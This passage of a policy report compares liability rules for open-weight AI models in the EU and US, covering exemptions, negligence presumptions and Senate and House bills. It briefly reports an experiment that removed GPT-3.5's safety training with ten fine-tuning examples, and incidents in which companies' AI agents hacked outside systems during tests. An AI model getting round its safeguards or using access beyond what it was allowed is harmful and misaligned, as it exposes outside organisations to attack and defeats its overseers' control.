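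Computing power is also a poor measure of danger. Gomes points out that models small enough to run and modify on ordinary computers may fall below the thresholds. Large models can too. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters in total, but a common formula puts its training at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. The formula multiplies six by the number of parameters active at a time (32 billion, according to Moonshot) and by the number of training tokens (15.5 trillion).

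The table shows what each supplier would have to do to avoid liability or meet its duties under the proposal. It leaves out duties under other laws.

| Proposal | University, small model | Foundation, highly capable model | Company selling hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption with liable integrators | Nothing, though integrators may ask for tests | Nothing, though integrators may ask for tests | No fixed tests; pays for defects however much it tested |
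| Atkinson's research safe harbour | Vet recipients and forbid commercial use | The same, and show that research is its main purpose | Cannot qualify |
| Choi's negligence rules | Test and warn with reasonable care, or publish on a research platform | Test and warn with reasonable care; a research platform might require vetted users | Test and warn with reasonable care |
| Wong's graded shields | Probably little, if the model counts as low-risk | Probably as much as without a shield | Depends on the model's risk |
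| Earned safe harbour | Standard tests and a specific model card | Hostile fine-tuning, outside review and staged release | The tests set for models of similar ability |
| SB 53's thresholds | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### Closed models and large firms

Many opponents of stronger liability expect it to favour companies that keep their weights private, because they can still block dangerous users. It may also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers, insurance and documentation over more revenue. *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) advises American policymakers against making developers broadly liable for downstream harm. Nobel and colleagues want open developers to face no stricter standard than closed ones, although an identical standard could still cost open developers more.

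A shift to closed models would not necessarily improve safety. Gomes expects restrictions on open models to push some users towards informal channels and foreign providers that are harder to supervise. He also cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) notes that security problems tend to be found and fixed faster in open-source software than in closed software, though the evidence is scarce. The comparison may not apply to downloaded weights, which developers cannot repair.

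Atkinson replies that open generative AI has not broken up the oligopoly. Suppliers of open models include Alibaba, Google and Meta, so a general exemption would protect some of the largest companies in the industry.

The concern about competition is reasonable but a weak argument for exempting only non-commercial suppliers. The open developers that compete most directly with large firms are start-ups that give away weights and sell services, and the Directive already makes them strictly liable. Lawmakers could help them by limiting liability for modified versions or setting lighter duties for small businesses. Ending the exemption would mainly affect universities and foundations. They matter to competition mostly because start-ups build on their models, and those start-ups would benefit if a university had to pay part of the damages.

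### The dispute in the European Parliament

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made negligence claims easier to win. If a victim proved that a developer had breached a duty of care meant to prevent that kind of damage, and that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output unless the developer proved otherwise. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if this causal link was excessively difficult to prove. The proposal had no exemption for open-source suppliers, but it was more lenient towards people who used AI outside their profession.

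It would therefore have complemented the exemption in the Product Liability Directive. A patient who sues an exempt university has to prove that the missing test would have changed the model's advice, and the presumption could have helped with that. The proposed disclosure rules would have been less useful because they covered only high-risk systems.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes and asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right,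 answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

Kokalari's answer does not settle the matter, because the AI Act does not compensate victims. The centre-right is also divided. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, lists the German conservative Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The recent calls respond largely to incidents in which companies' AI agents reached outside organisations during tests.

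By late October the Commission had not proposed a new text, so it was unclear how an act would treat free models. Bringing back the 2022 proposal would keep the exemption from strict liability but make negligence claims against exempt developers more credible. Van Sparrentak's idea could go much further, because an act that covered development would apply before anyone had placed a model on the market, and the current exemption depends on that step.

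### Bills in the US Congress

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). The bill would classify AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Developers could be liable for defective design, failure to warn, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*). Deployers, the businesses that put a system to use, would count as developers if they substantially modified it.

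These provisions divide responsibility between developers and deployers, not between commercial and non-commercial suppliers. According to National Law Review, a deployer could ask to be dismissed from the case when the developer is available and solvent. If courts treated a university that publishes weights as a developer, it could therefore end up worse off than the company using its model, which is nearly the reverse of the EU's arrangement.

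The bill would also weaken the "as is" terms in open-source licences, because developers could not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit their liability to deployers. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site, lists the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee in September 2025 as the last action. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027.

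Hawley returned to the subject in autumn 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes his plan to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced the bill. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so a university that skipped a test through inexperience would probably not be liable, but a company that found its model hacking other systems and released it anyway might be.

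At a hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for AI developers. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. A week later, the House Democrat Lori Trahan presented her CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

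Senate leaders have also discussed a rule based on capability. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models. Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft covers only the most advanced models, would override state AI laws, and had not been published by mid-September.

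A power to block releases would matter more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a regulator could act while the decision was still reversible. The draft would almost certainly not cover the university or the company, and it would cover the foundation only if its model counted among the most advanced. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that the negotiations had stalled.

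If Congress does override state laws, it will matter a great deal whether victims can still sue under ordinary state tort law. Ball has drafted a federal statute that would preserve the common law but replace state rules on how developers design, train, test and release models. He believes those rules burden start-ups and open-source communities. Under his statute, the university would have no state testing rules to follow, but a patient could still sue it for negligence.
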